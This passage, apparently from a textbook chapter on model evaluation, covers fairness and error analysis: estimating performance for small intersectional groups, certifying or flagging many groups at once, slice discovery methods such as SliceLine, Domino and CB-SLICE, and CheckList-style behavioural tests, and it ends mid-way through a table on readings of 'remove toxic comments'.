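Six Hispanic women over 80 reveal little about a model's accuracy for that group, but the sample contains many other Hispanic patients, women and people over 80. The structured regression of Herlihy and colleagues uses all of them. For each group a, let Zₐ be the observed performance and μₐ the true performance. The method models the true performance as

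μₐ = θ₀ + θ · φₐ,

where θ₀ is a constant, φₐ is a list of features describing the group, and θ contains a coefficient for each feature.

Some features stand for a single attribute value, such as "Hispanic" or "aged 80 to 99". Groups with the same value share its coefficient, which lets the method pool information across them. Each full intersection also has its own feature, so the model can represent a group whose separate attributes don't explain its performance. The diabetes example has 32 features for intersections and 10 for single values. The researchers added seven more for other characteristics, such as each group's average number of earlier hospital visits.

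With more features than groups, an ordinary regression could simply reproduce the observed results. The method therefore uses lasso regression, which penalises large coefficients and sets many of them to zero. It chooses the coefficients that minimise

Σₐ (θ₀ + θ · φₐ − Zₐ)² / σₐ² + λ Σⱼ |θⱼ|.

Here σₐ² is the variance of the observed result for group a, so noisy results count for less. A small group gives a poor estimate of its own variance, so the method estimates a single variance σ² from all groups and sets σₐ² = σ²/nₐ, where nₐ is the number of cases in group a. The penalty λ controls how much the estimates can differ from one another. If λ is zero, each group keeps its observed result, and if λ is very large, every group gets the same weighted average. The researchers chose λ by cross-validation, which repeatedly fits the model to part of the data and checks it on the rest.

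The researchers tested the method on samples of 5,000 from a set of 73,988 hospital admissions, to compare the estimates with each group's actual performance in the full set. The estimates were considerably more accurate than averages calculated separately for each group, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. The confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower and still contained the true value about as often as they should. Two older methods that also pull estimates towards an average, James–Stein and empirical Bayes, were similarly accurate, but the researchers knew of no standard way to calculate confidence intervals for them.

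The formula for empirical Bayes makes the cost of this approach easy to see. If m is the average across groups and τ² is the variance of true performance between groups, the estimate is

m + τ²/(τ² + σₐ²) × (Zₐ − m).

Suppose the average accuracy is 80%, true accuracy typically varies between groups by 5 points, and one group has an observed accuracy of 60%. The estimate for that group is about 74% with 25 cases and about 60.5% with 2,500. Moving small groups' estimates closer to the average is sensible when most of their extreme results are due to chance. But if a model follows a different rule for one rare combination of attributes, the method will understate the gap until the group has more data. Evaluators should therefore publish each group's observed result and number of cases beside the estimate.

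Structured regression can't make up for too little data. In the diabetes data, Herlihy and colleagues found no detectable difference in false-negative rates between groups, but they concluded that the samples were too small to tell whether the rates differed.

### Checking many groups at once

An evaluator who checks enough groups will find a bad result somewhere by chance. If a model's true accuracy is 80% for each of 100 groups, and each group has 25 cases, there is about an 83% chance that at least one group will score 60% or lower. Calculating a separate 95% confidence interval for each group doesn't solve this, because each interval has its own chance of missing the true value.

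Cherian and Candès address this with two procedures. The first certifies that groups meet a standard, and the second flags groups that do not. Both need only the model's outputs on data it was not trained on. Certification uses the bootstrap, a method that estimates chance variation by resampling the data:

1. Draw a new dataset of the same size from the test cases, with replacement, so that some cases appear several times and others not at all.
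2. For every group, calculate how much its result differs from its result in the original data, and scale this difference to allow for the group's size.
3. Record the largest scaled difference across all groups.
4. Repeat this several hundred times, and find the value that 95% of the largest differences do not exceed.

This value determines the margin of error for every group. Because it comes from the largest difference in each resample, all the bounds hold at once with a probability of about 95% in large samples. The resampling also accounts for overlap between groups, such as "women" and "women under 25". The scaling keeps the margins usable for moderately small groups, but groups below a chosen share of the data, such as 1%, still get very wide margins.

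The guarantee is only approximate in small samples. In one simulation with a target of 90%, all the bounds held simultaneously in 84% of trials with 100 cases and 88% with 1,600. Certification also needs a lot of data to be useful. In the same simulation, with 100 cases in total, it confirmed only 15% of the groups that truly met the standard, compared with 74% with 1,600.

Cherian and Candès allow more mistakes when flagging groups, since a false alarm usually does less harm than a false assurance. They control the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are wrong. They do this with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which ranks the groups by p-value from smallest to largest. With m groups and a permitted rate of 10%, it finds the last group whose p-value is no larger than its rank times 0.1/m, then flags that group and all those ranked before it.

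They applied this to every combination of race, sex and age group in COMPAS, looking for false-positive rates at least 5 points above average. The procedure flagged nearly every group under 25, so a comparison by race alone would have missed much of the pattern. The flagged groups again depended on the metric. When they looked for groups in which a high-risk score was less informative than average, the procedure flagged women, women under 25 and Caucasian women under 25.

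Many small groups will be neither certified nor flagged. If a model passes unless someone proves a gap, its developers have little reason to collect more data on these groups. Requiring developers to show that every group meets the standard gives them a reason to do so. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) supports this requirement with experiments in which metrics based on hypothesis tests encouraged collecting more data.

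### Why checking every subgroup is hard

A model can look fair when each attribute is measured separately and still treat combinations of attributes very differently. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) imagine a population divided evenly by race (Black or white) and, independently, by gender, and a classifier that accepts only Black men and white women. It accepts half of each gender and half of each race, but no Black women or white men.

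Testing all combinations would solve this example, and a computer can easily test 1,024 intersections. But the number of possible groups grows quickly with the number of attributes. For each yes-or-no attribute, a group definition can require a "yes", require a "no" or ignore the attribute, so 30 attributes give 3³⁰, or about 206 trillion, possible groups.

Kearns and colleagues asked whether an algorithm could find an unfairly treated group without testing every group. For each group, they multiply its share of the population by the gap between its acceptance rate and the overall rate. An audit must find a group whose product exceeds a set tolerance, if one exists. A tolerance of 0.01 would permit a 50-percentage-point gap in a group that makes up 2% of the population, so a successful audit can still leave large gaps in small groups.

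They proved that this search is equivalent to a well-known learning problem. Suppose a model accepts half of 1,000 people, including 80 of the 100 people in one group. Someone who guesses "accepted" for everyone in the group and "rejected" for everyone else will be right about those 80 people and the 480 people outside the group whom the model rejects. That is 56% of the total, which is better than chance. An unfairly treated group therefore gives a rule for predicting the model's decisions. Conversely, if a rule based on the protected attributes predicts the decisions better than chance, either the people who fit the rule or those who don't form a group with an unusual acceptance rate.

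Finding such a rule when none may be perfect is called agnostic learning. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no algorithm can always do this in polynomial time, so the running time can grow faster than any fixed power of the number of attributes. This holds even for simple rules, such as "over 60, rural and uninsured" or a threshold on a weighted sum of attributes. Auditing is therefore equally hard in the worst case. The same result applies to false-positive rates, which an auditor can study by keeping only people whose true label is negative.

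More data would not remove this obstacle, because the difficulty is in the search. But real data are often easier to search than the worst case. Kearns and colleagues used ordinary linear regression to look for unfairly treated groups defined by 18 attributes in a dataset about communities and crime, and the search worked well enough to guide the training of fairer classifiers. An evaluator can do something similar by training a simple model to predict another model's mistakes from the recorded attributes, then using fresh data to test any group the simple model identifies. Even if the search finds nothing, a badly served group may still exist.

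### A shopping assistant tested with real users

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared how well a GPT-4o customer-service agent worked for speakers of two English dialects. The study used 18 online shopping tasks, such as returning an order, three at each of six difficulty levels. Each participant completed four of them by chatting with the agent. A task counted as successful only if the agent made exactly the right changes to the shop's database and gave the customer all the required information.

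The American participants described themselves as either white speakers of Standard American English or Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The researchers recruited about 40 people for each combination of dialect and age group, but found only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English aged 55 or over.

| Age | Success rate, Standard American English | Success rate, African American Vernacular English |
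|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 49.2% | 41.0% |
| 35–54 | 52.2% | 39.9% |
| 55 and over | 52.1% | 33.4% |
| All | 50.6% | 39.4% |

The overall gap of 11.2 points remained statistically significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The 45.2% success rate for all American participants does not show this gap. A breakdown by dialect alone would have missed the larger gap of nearly 19 points among older people.

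The figure for older speakers of African American Vernacular English is the least certain. If all 22 people completed four tasks, it is based on 88 conversations. A Wilson interval would be about 24% to 44%, and the true uncertainty is greater because each person contributed several conversations. The study also cannot separate the effect of dialect from that of race, since the two groups differed in both.

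The researchers also ran the tasks with language models playing the customers, a common way to save money. The agent's success with simulated customers differed from its success with real ones by an average of 11.7 points across difficulty levels for speakers of Standard American English, and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. A developer who relied on simulated customers would therefore have measured the agent's performance least accurately for speakers of African American Vernacular English, the group it served worst.

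The gap persists in models newer than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 and several open models on about 300 questions in each dialect, covering mathematics, algorithms, logic and planning. The questions came in pairs with the same meaning, and every model family did worse on those in African American Vernacular English. Differences in what users chose to ask might explain the result of the shopping study, but they cannot explain this one because the wording was prepared in advance.

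### Signs of a badly made evaluation

A common problem is choosing groups after seeing the results. An analyst who divides the data 40 ways and reports only the division with the largest gap has probably exaggerated its size. Reporting only divisions without a gap may hide a real one. Looking for unexpected groups is still worthwhile, and Cherian and Candès suggest using one part of the data to find interesting groups and the rest to test them. A reader should be able to see how many groups, metrics and comparisons the evaluators tried, and which they chose beforehand.

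Without confidence intervals, readers can't tell whether a low score reflects poor performance or a small sample. In *DiverValue-Bench* (2025), every language model scored 0% on alignment with the values of East Asian users aged 65 and over. The evaluators attributed this to too little data rather than to age. Zero successes in five cases, for example, would be compatible with a true rate as high as 43%. Small samples can also make rankings of groups unreliable. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) found larger disparities by religion than by race, age or gender, but warned that religion also had the smallest sample, with 40 pairs made from eight templates.

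Some evaluators avoid tiny samples by merging small groups into a category such as "other". Suppose a model is right for 38 of 40 people in one group and 2 of 10 in another. Their combined accuracy is 80%, which may look ordinary. Herlihy and colleagues warn that merging or excluding small groups can hide harm to the people whom a breakdown by several attributes is meant to reveal. Listing each group with its number of cases and an uncertainty interval, however wide, is better, even if the only conclusion is that the evaluators need more data.

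## Searching automatically for slices on which the model does badly

The groups in a disaggregated evaluation come from recorded attributes. Slice discovery methods can also find failures that no recorded attribute describes.

*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the need for such methods with models that detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat the condition by inserting a chest drain, so many X-rays labelled as pneumothorax show one. A model can score well by detecting the drain, but it will then miss patients who do not yet have one.

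Oakden-Rayner and colleagues named this problem hidden stratification in 2019. It occurs when one label covers several kinds of case that the dataset does not distinguish. For chest X-rays, "find collapsed lungs" and "find chest drains" are rival readings of the goal. The two readings disagree on X-rays that show a collapsed lung without a drain, or a drain without a collapsed lung. A search might find these X-rays even if nobody had thought of drains.

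### What counts as an error slice

Let ℓ(x) be the model's loss on input x, which in the simplest case is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. A membership function g(x) equals 1 for inputs in the slice and 0 for all others. The slice is an error slice if it contains at least m inputs and

(mean loss where g(x) = 1) − (mean loss on all inputs) > τ.

*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives this inequality as the traditional definition. The evaluator chooses the threshold τ and the minimum size m, which keeps a few chance errors from counting as a slice. Eyuboglu and colleagues compare the slice with the rest of the data instead of the overall mean, which makes the gap larger when the slice is large.

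These conditions alone are too easy to satisfy. A slice of exactly the inputs the model got wrong has the highest possible mean loss, but the evaluator learns nothing new from it. A slice must also be coherent, meaning that people can recognise what its members have in common. Slice discovery methods differ mainly in how they enforce this. Some allow only combinations of recorded features, some only groups of inputs that resemble each other, and some recent ones only conditions that someone could put into words.

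As the health-risk algorithm showed, scoring against the wrong outcome can also hide the people whom a model serves badly, however thorough the search.

### Searching the columns of a table

In tabular data, a slice is a conjunction of feature values, such as "rural and over 60". Slices form a lattice, with single conditions at the top, pairs below them, then triples and so on. With 20 features of five values each, there are 100 single conditions, 4,750 pairs and 142,500 triples, so the algorithms need ways to avoid checking them all.

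Slice Finder, which Chung and colleagues published in 2019, works down the lattice one level at a time. For each slice it calculates an effect size,

√2 × (mean loss in slice − mean loss elsewhere) / √(variance in slice + variance elsewhere).

Slice Finder reports a slice if the effect size passes a threshold and the difference is statistically significant. It adds conditions only to slices that fail either test. This produces a short list of broad slices, which are easy to understand but may contain narrower slices on which the model does worse. For example, it could report "rural", with an error rate of 15%, and never reach "rural and uninsured", with an error rate of 60%.

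SliceLine, which Sagadeeva and Boehm published in 2021, looks for the slices with the highest scores at any level. With n cases in total, the score is

α × (error rate in slice / overall error rate − 1) − (1 − α) × (n / slice size − 1).

The first term rewards a high error rate, the second penalises a small slice, and α sets the balance between them. The table shows three hypothetical slices from a test set of 10,000 cases with an overall error rate of 5%.

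| Slice size | Error rate | Score with α = 0.95 | Score with α = 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 10% | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| 200 | 40% | 4.20 | 6.72 |
| 20 | 60% | −14.50 | 8.45 |

When α is 0.95, the slice of 200 ranks first and the slice of 20 is disqualified because its score is negative. Raising α to 0.995 puts the slice of 20 first.

SliceLine can skip most of the lattice because adding a condition to a slice never adds cases or errors. If a condition covers fewer than m cases, so does every conjunction that includes it, so SliceLine can discard them all. It can also calculate the highest score that a conjunction could reach from the sizes and errors of the slices above it. In the example with α at 0.95, no slice with only 12 errors can have a positive score, whatever its size, so SliceLine can skip every conjunction that includes a condition covering only 12 errors. This pruning never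 discards one of the best slices, so it gives the same results as a full search.

### Searching by similarity

Photographs and free text have no columns to combine, so the usual substitute is an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network computes for each input so that similar inputs get similar lists.

GEORGE, a method that Sohoni and colleagues published in 2020, reduces the embeddings to a few dimensions and clusters the inputs of each class separately. This suits hidden stratification, where one label covers different kinds of case. But the model doesn't necessarily do badly on a cluster of similar inputs. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that adding each input's loss to its embedding before clustering often failed to solve this problem, probably because the many other dimensions outweighed the loss.

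Spotlight, by d'Eon and colleagues, searches directly for a region of high loss. It gives each input a weight that falls with distance from a central point, then moves the point and adjusts the width to maximise the weighted average loss. Without a minimum size, the region would shrink to the single worst input. The recommended minimum is 2% of the data, or 200 images out of 10,000, which can dilute a smaller group of failures. If a model fails on 50 unusual images and on 4% of the images around them, a region of 200 has an error rate of only 28%. Spotlight also does not distinguish false positives from false negatives, because both have a high loss.

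#### Domino's mixture model

Domino starts with embeddings from a network such as CLIP, which learned from pairs of images and captions and can place both in the same space. It then assumes that every input comes from one of several slices. Each slice j has a typical embedding, a typical mix of true labels and a typical mix of predictions. For inputs with embedding zᵢ, true label yᵢ and prediction ŷᵢ, Domino chooses the slices that maximise

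Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(j) × P(zᵢ | j) × P(yᵢ | j)^γ × P(ŷᵢ | j)^γ.

P(j) is the slice's share of the data, and P(zᵢ | j) is a bell-shaped distribution around the slice's centre. The fitting procedure alternates between estimating which slice each input belongs to and updating the slices to fit those estimates. Each slice starts from one cell of the confusion matrix, the table that counts the inputs with each combination of true label and prediction. Eyuboglu and colleagues fitted 25 slices and kept those whose predictions differed most from their labels.

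The error weight γ controls how much labels and predictions count relative to the similarity of the images. Suppose an image's embedding fits slice A 20 times better than slice B, but its label and prediction are 9 times as probable in B, where most images are mistakes of the same kind. If the slices are equally large and γ is 1, the odds are 20 to 9 in favour of A. With γ at 2, the 9 becomes 81 and the odds are about 4 to 1 in favour of B. With γ at 10, the value used in the experiments, the 9 becomes about 3.5 billion. Such a high weight can be reasonable because embeddings have many dimensions, so differences in fit can also be enormous. But too high a weight groups mistakes that have nothing else in common, while the slices found with too low a weight are coherent but include ones on which the model does well.

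Finally, Domino describes each slice by subtracting the average embedding of the slice's most common class from the average embedding of the slice, then finding the phrase whose embedding best matches the difference. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues tried this in *An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino* on a standard image classifier that had made 155 mistakes when separating cars from other objects in 50,000 photographs. The slices, which nobody had planted, included car interiors, vintage trucks, racing cars and one whose images seemed to have nothing in common. The interiors also raise a question about the goal, since someone collecting photographs of cars may or may not want them.

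### How often a search finds a planted slice

Nobody knows all of a real model's weaknesses, so researchers usually test these methods by creating a weakness and checking whether the search finds it. Eyuboglu and colleagues did this in 1,235 settings: 984 with everyday images, 221 with chest X-rays and 30 with recordings of brain activity. They planted three kinds of slice:

- In rare slices, a subclass made up only 1% to 10% of its class in training.
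- In noisy-label slices, 1% to 30% of the training labels were wrong.
- In correlation slices, the label was correlated with another feature, and the slice contained the inputs where the two disagreed.

Correlation slices are the most relevant to finding a wrong reading, because they contain the inputs on which "detect the target" and "detect the correlated feature" give different answers. In one example, the researchers selected photographs of celebrities so that wearing a necktie and wearing glasses had a correlation of 0.8. Of the people without a necktie, a model trained to detect neckties correctly rejected 99.1% overall, but only about half of those who wore glasses. The ten images that Domino ranked as most typical of one slice all showed people with glasses and no necktie.

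The usual measure of success, precision-at-10, is the proportion of those top ten images that belong to the planted slice, calculated for whichever discovered slice matches it best. A search can therefore score 100% without finding every image in the planted slice.

Across all settings, Domino identified 36% of the planted slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. This figure may understate how well it finds weaknesses, because a trained model may have some that were not planted, and a search gets no credit for finding those. Domino's top-ranked description was the planted slice's name or a synonym in 41% of correlation settings with everyday images, and in a slightly smaller share of the other settings.

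With trained models and everyday images, CLIP embeddings scored nearly 15 points higher than the activations of the model under test. The gap was much smaller for correlation slices, probably because a model that relies on glasses has to represent them in its activations.

For correlation slices in everyday images, Domino's mixture model did worse than a far simpler method that only sorts the inputs into the cells of the confusion matrix. If a model treats glasses as a sign of a necktie, most of its false positives will be people with glasses, so the list of false positives is close to the planted slice. An evaluator who suspects this kind of shortcut should look through the false positives and false negatives separately before trying a more complex method.

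### Stating a hypothesis and testing it

Some failures are hard to describe as a region of similar inputs. An object detector might miss bicycles that a person partly hides, whatever else is in the photograph. GH-ESD starts with sentences describing possible failures and checks them one by one:

1. A language model writes hypotheses from a description of the task, such as "bicycle at night", and from captions of regions in sample images.
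2. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, judges whether each hypothesis applies to each object. The probability it gives to "yes" relative to "no" becomes a matching score between 0 and 1.
3. The method discards objects with scores of 0.5 or less, sorts the rest by score and slides a window along them. In each window, it fits a straight line relating error to matching score.
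4. It keeps the hypothesis if the steepest of these lines has a slope above 0.2.

If partly hidden bicycles cause errors, the error rate should rise as the description fits better. Taking the steepest line is a lenient test of this. Across a window where scores run from 0.90 to 0.95, a slope of 0.2 is a rise in the error rate of only one percentage point, which could easily happen by chance. Zhang and colleagues also tried a stricter test, which requires a statistically significant rank correlation of at least 0.5. It performed about as well (an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.78 against 0.77), so there is little reason to prefer the lenient one.

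Zhang and colleagues built their benchmark by running four object detectors and a segmentation model on about 12,000 photographs. Three computer-vision researchers examined the pooled errors and defined 21 slices each for detection and segmentation, and annotators spent 1,500 hours matching errors to them. The slices came from real mistakes, but the researchers replaced the models' predictions with correct ones for objects outside the slices, which removed the unrelated errors that make a real search difficult.

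On the detection slices, GH-ESD had a precision-at-10 of 0.73, compared with 0.63 for HiBug2, the best older method. HiBug2 uses a vision-language model to tag images and then searches combinations of tags, much as SliceLine searches columns. It returned 3,666 slices, of which 36% were relevant to a slice the experts had defined, while GH-ESD returned 102, of which 74% were relevant. The language model that made these relevance judgements had also written GH-ESD's hypotheses, so it may have been biased towards them.

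Most of GH-ESD's success came from the language model's general knowledge. Hypotheses written from the task description alone scored 0.62, compared with 0.21 for those written from image captions alone. The method may therefore work less well when a failure is specific to one dataset.

### Clustering mistaken concepts

A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts that people can name, such as "black bill" or "medium size", and then predicts the label from those concepts alone. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) uses this structure to trace errors to particular concepts. For each misclassified input, the method sets one concept at a time to "absent" or "present" and measures how much the predicted label probabilities change, weighting each change by the probability the model assigned to that value. It keeps the ten most influential concepts for each class.

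CB-SLICE then clusters the misclassified inputs by the model's confidence in these concepts. Extra terms in the loss favour clusters whose inputs share both the true concept values and the model's predictions of them. The method describes each cluster by the concepts that most affect whether an input belongs to it. If the model got those concepts right but the label wrong, the cluster probably contains a combination of concepts that was rare in training.

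The table gives precision-at-10 for concept bottleneck models whose two stages the researchers trained one after the other.

| Dataset and slices to recover | CB-SLICE | Domino | GEORGE | HiBug2 | Spotlight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: land birds on water, water birds on land | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| CelebA: blond men, and a group of women | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.00 |
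| MetaShift: cats outdoors, dogs indoors | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| MNIST-Sum: pairs of 1s that are not red, rare pairs of 2s | 0.95 | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

Waterbirds consists of birds pasted onto backgrounds, with about 95% of the training images showing the expected combination. MetaShift has about five times as many cats indoors as outdoors, and about five times as many dogs outdoors as indoors. In MNIST-Sum, where the task is to add two handwritten digits, Konforti and colleagues coloured 90% of the pairs of 1s red and removed 90% of the pairs of 2s. The correlations in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, were already in the data. The definition of CelebA's second slice is unclear, because one passage describes women with heavy make-up but the accuracy figures are for women without lipstick.

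CB-SLICE had several advantages in this comparison. Its concept labels included the planted features, such as the background and the colour red, so someone had already named the features it needed to find. It clustered only mistakes, while other methods also had to handle correct answers. It also used 7 to 16 slices, compared with 2 to 8 in most runs of Domino, GEORGE and Spotlight, and more slices give a method more chances because precision-at-10 counts only the best match.

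Other benchmark figures depend just as much on the set-up. Zhang and colleagues report a perfect 1.00 for Domino on Waterbirds, but Konforti and colleagues found between 0.53 and 0.72 after resampling the validation images to keep unusual combinations as rare as in training. Their resampling left only 44 water birds on land, which is closer to what an evaluator faces when they don't know which inputs to collect.

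CB-SLICE's most useful result may be an error pattern that nobody deliberately built into the dataset. In Waterbirds, it found land birds that the model mistook for water birds because the model had misclassified them as "medium size". About 94% of medium-sized birds in the dataset are water birds. The model correctly classified about 80% of land birds on water, so the background alone does not explain the errors, and an evaluator who tested only the background would have missed this pattern.

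### Hidden subgroups in medical images

Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, tested slice discovery on chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions. They used a version of Domino that clusters inputs by embedding and prediction, without the true labels, so that hospitals could form subgroups from unlabelled images. Measuring accuracy within the subgroups still requires labels.

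Bissoto and colleagues added two marks to X-rays, bright vertical lines that they treated as a recorded attribute and a hospital tag that they treated as hidden. Each mark appeared with a probability of 60%, 70% or 80% on X-rays showing an enlarged heart, and 40%, 30% or 20%, respectively, on the others. In the test images, each mark was equally common with and without an enlarged heart. Splitting the results by the recorded lines revealed some difference in accuracy but missed the much larger difference due to the tag. The automatically discovered subgroups captured that larger difference without labels for either mark, although some subgroups matched neither mark.

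With the original images, the search found X-ray subgroups with an accuracy below 60%, while most subgroups had around 90%. Splitting by patient data revealed no group that low. The subgroups also did not match sex, age or ethnicity, so the search cannot replace a breakdown by these attributes. For skin lesions, the subgroups matched colour and area well, but splitting the data by those features alone did not reveal the same gaps.

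The most striking result was a subgroup of 738 skin images, 17 of them malignant, on which the model's accuracy was only 5%. Malignant lesions are rare, and the method groups images partly by prediction, so it may simply have gathered harmless lesions that the model called malignant. If the model had called all 738 malignant, its accuracy would have been about 2%. The subgroup shows that the model raises many false alarms, but it does not necessarily show that these lesions share some hidden feature.

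The comparison with patient data also favours the discovered subgroups, because the researchers always formed 15 of them, and the gap between the best and worst of 15 groups tends to be larger than the gap between two, even by chance. One reviewer criticised the lack of statistical tests, and Bissoto and colleagues said they would add them in later work. The experiment with the planted tag is therefore stronger evidence for the method than the gaps in the original images.

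### Checking that a slice is not a fluke

Searching through thousands of slices is even more likely to produce chance findings than testing a few groups chosen beforehand. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, propose checking candidate slices against decoys. They split the test cases in two and, on one half, calculate the difference in error rate between cases with and without each candidate property. They then create decoys by shuffling which cases have the property, and repeat the calculation to see how large a difference chance alone can produce. They count a property as confirmed if its difference exceeds a threshold based on the decoys and the same group does worse by at least 10 percentage points on the other half.

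In a test on Claude Haiku 4.5 with 160 questions that required looking up codes in linked tables, the procedure confirmed six patterns. Five of them involved questions with a long chain of lookups, where the error rate was 65%, compared with 7.5% for the rest. Overlapping slices like these often have one cause, so the number of slices found is a poor guide to how many problems a model has.

SliceLine found groups with high error rates in samples from two public benchmarks, MuSiQue and LongBench v2, but the procedure confirmed none of the properties that Repantis and colleagues had chosen to test. The samples had only 150 and 115 questions, so a real difference would have had to be roughly 36 points on MuSiQue or 46 on LongBench v2 for the procedure to have about an 80% chance of confirming it.

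Decoys had no clear advantage over the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which confirmed the same six patterns. When Repantis and colleagues shuffled the errors so that no real pattern remained, the decoy procedure still confirmed at least one pattern in 8.5% of trials on LongBench v2, compared with 1.4% for Benjamini–Hochberg. Benjamini–Hochberg, together with a check on fresh data, is therefore the better default.

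### Choosing a method

The type of data usually narrows the choice:

| Situation | Suitable method | What it requires | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tables, or text and images with tags | SliceLine or Slice Finder | Feature values and the loss for each case | Cannot find a slice that no combination of columns describes |
| Images without tags, with access only to the model's outputs | Domino | Outputs, labels and an outside embedding | Misses many slices, and some that it returns are incoherent |
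| A suspected shortcut | Confusion matrix, then clusters of the model's activations | Labels, and access to the model's internals for the clusters | Activations work less well for other kinds of slice |
| Object detection or segmentation | GH-ESD | Located errors, a language model and a vision-language model | Limited to hypotheses that the language model writes |
| Concept bottleneck models | CB-SLICE | Accurate concept labels | Limited to the labelled concepts |

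Evaluators can train a concept bottleneck model just to use CB-SLICE, but the slices will then show where the new model fails. The original model may have learned a different rule from the same data.

For text, evaluators can compute simple features such as length, topic or number of names and search the resulting table. They can also cluster text embeddings. People can help guide the search too. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025), which studies classifying toxic comments, a person says whether selected examples belong to a slice, and the algorithm uses these answers to find the rest of the slice.

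Whichever method evaluators choose, the settings can change the answer:

- **The number of slices.** Too few slices merge unrelated failures, and too many split one failure into pieces that are too small to test. Konforti and colleagues suggest increasing the number until the fit stops improving, which on MNIST-Sum happened at between 5 and 10 slices.
- **The error weight.** Bissoto and colleagues raised γ until the subgroups began to lose coherence, which gave 10 for X-rays and 50 for skin lesions. They measured coherence by comparing the subgroups with recorded attributes, so someone without such records would have to judge it by looking at examples.
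- **The minimum size.** A high minimum hides small groups of disputed inputs, and a low one lets in more flukes. Evaluators can set it by deciding how small a slice they would act on, then checking that they have enough data to measure one of that size.
- **The embedding.** A slice can escape the search if the embedding does not represent what its members share. Eyuboglu and colleagues expected CLIP to represent X-rays poorly, but Bissoto and colleagues found that a version trained on biomedical images gave similar results.

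It is sensible to run the search with several settings and random seeds and to prioritise slices that keep appearing. Someone should then look at the correctly classified members of each slice as well as the mistakes, because people can easily see a pattern in the errors that is just as common elsewhere.

### Repeating the search after an update

A model can learn a different rule when its developers retrain it, so slices found on the old version do not show where the new one fails. After each update, evaluators should measure the new model on the old slices and also search for new ones.

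Evaluators who want to compare versions of a model need to keep each slice's membership fixed. Domino assigns inputs to slices partly by the model's predictions, and CB-SLICE clusters only the model's mistakes, so running either method again on a new version changes the slices as well as the scores. They can avoid this by defining each slice with a rule that does not depend on the model, such as "X-rays with a collapsed lung and no drain", and labelling the matching cases once.

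They should also measure both versions on new cases that fit the rule. The search selected the original slice because the old model did badly there, and some of those errors were probably due to chance. If the old model had an error rate of 40% on the original cases but 30% on new ones, and the updated model also has 30% on new ones, the update has not improved the model on that slice.

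## Writing a checklist of behavioural tests

Once evaluators can describe a slice in words, such as "X-rays with a collapsed lung and no drain", they can turn the description into a behavioural test. Such tests are especially useful for language tasks, because testers can write the disputed inputs instead of hoping a dataset contains them, but deciding which tests to write is the hard part.

### A grid of capabilities and test types

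Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, introduced a method called CheckList, which they adapted from software testing. The tester draws a grid whose rows are capabilities that the task requires, such as understanding negation, coping with typos or following changes over time. The columns are three types of test:

- A minimum functionality test is a set of simple inputs with known answers. For example, a model that classifies sentiment should call "I didn't love the food" negative.
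- An invariance test changes an input in a way that should not affect the output, such as replacing one city with another in a message to an airline.
- A directional expectation test changes an input in a way that should have a predictable effect. Adding "You are lame" to a message should not make its predicted sentiment more positive.

The second and third types need no labelled data, because the tester compares two outputs of the same model. The tester must still decide how large a change counts. Ribeiro and colleagues counted an invariance failure only if the prediction changed and its probability moved by more than 0.1.

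Templates let a tester write many cases quickly. The template "I (negation) (positive verb) the (thing)" produces 1,000 sentences from 5 negations, 10 verbs and 20 things. A language model can suggest words for the gaps, and the tester removes the unsuitable ones. The test result is a failure rate, the share of cases in which the model's output breaks the stated expectation.

A model can be accurate on ordinary data and still fail most tests of a single capability. A sentiment classifier based on the language model BERT correctly classified 91.5% of the benchmark sentences containing a negation, but it failed on 84.8% of simple sentences with the negation at the end, such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." Many of the benchmark sentences probably contained other clues to the answer.

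#### The user study

Ribeiro and colleagues also tested whether the grid helps people find faults. They gave 18 people with experience in language processing two hours to test a model that detects duplicate questions. Six received no guidance, six received a list of capabilities, and six received the list and the template tools. All 18 wrote only minimum functionality tests. The table shows averages per person.

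| | No guidance | List of capabilities | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Cases per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Capabilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Faults rated at least 3 out of 5 for severity | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Most of the improvement came from the list of capabilities. Templates multiplied the number of cases by about 40 but added less than one serious fault per person. That difference is small, and each condition had only six people. Participants rated the severity of their own findings, though a new rater gave nearly the same results overall. The models in the study are long out of date, but the result still suggests that testers without a list overlook whole capabilities.

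### Two readings of "remove toxic comments"

Suppose a forum tells a model to "remove toxic comments". Under reading A, the model should remove any comment that contains a word from a list of slurs and swear words. Under reading B, it should remove any comment that attacks or threatens people. Four rows of tests separate the two readings:

| Row | Example | Reading A (offensive words) | Reading B (attacks on people) |
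|---|---|---|---|
| Reclaimed slur | A gay man affectionately calls himself and his friends by an anti-gay slur | Remove | Keep |
| Polite threat | "It would be a pity if something happened to you on your way home." | Keep | Remove |
| Quoted abuse | "A man on the bus called me a stupid bitch today." | Remove | Keep |
| Profanity without a target | "Holy shit, what a goal!" | Remove | Keep |

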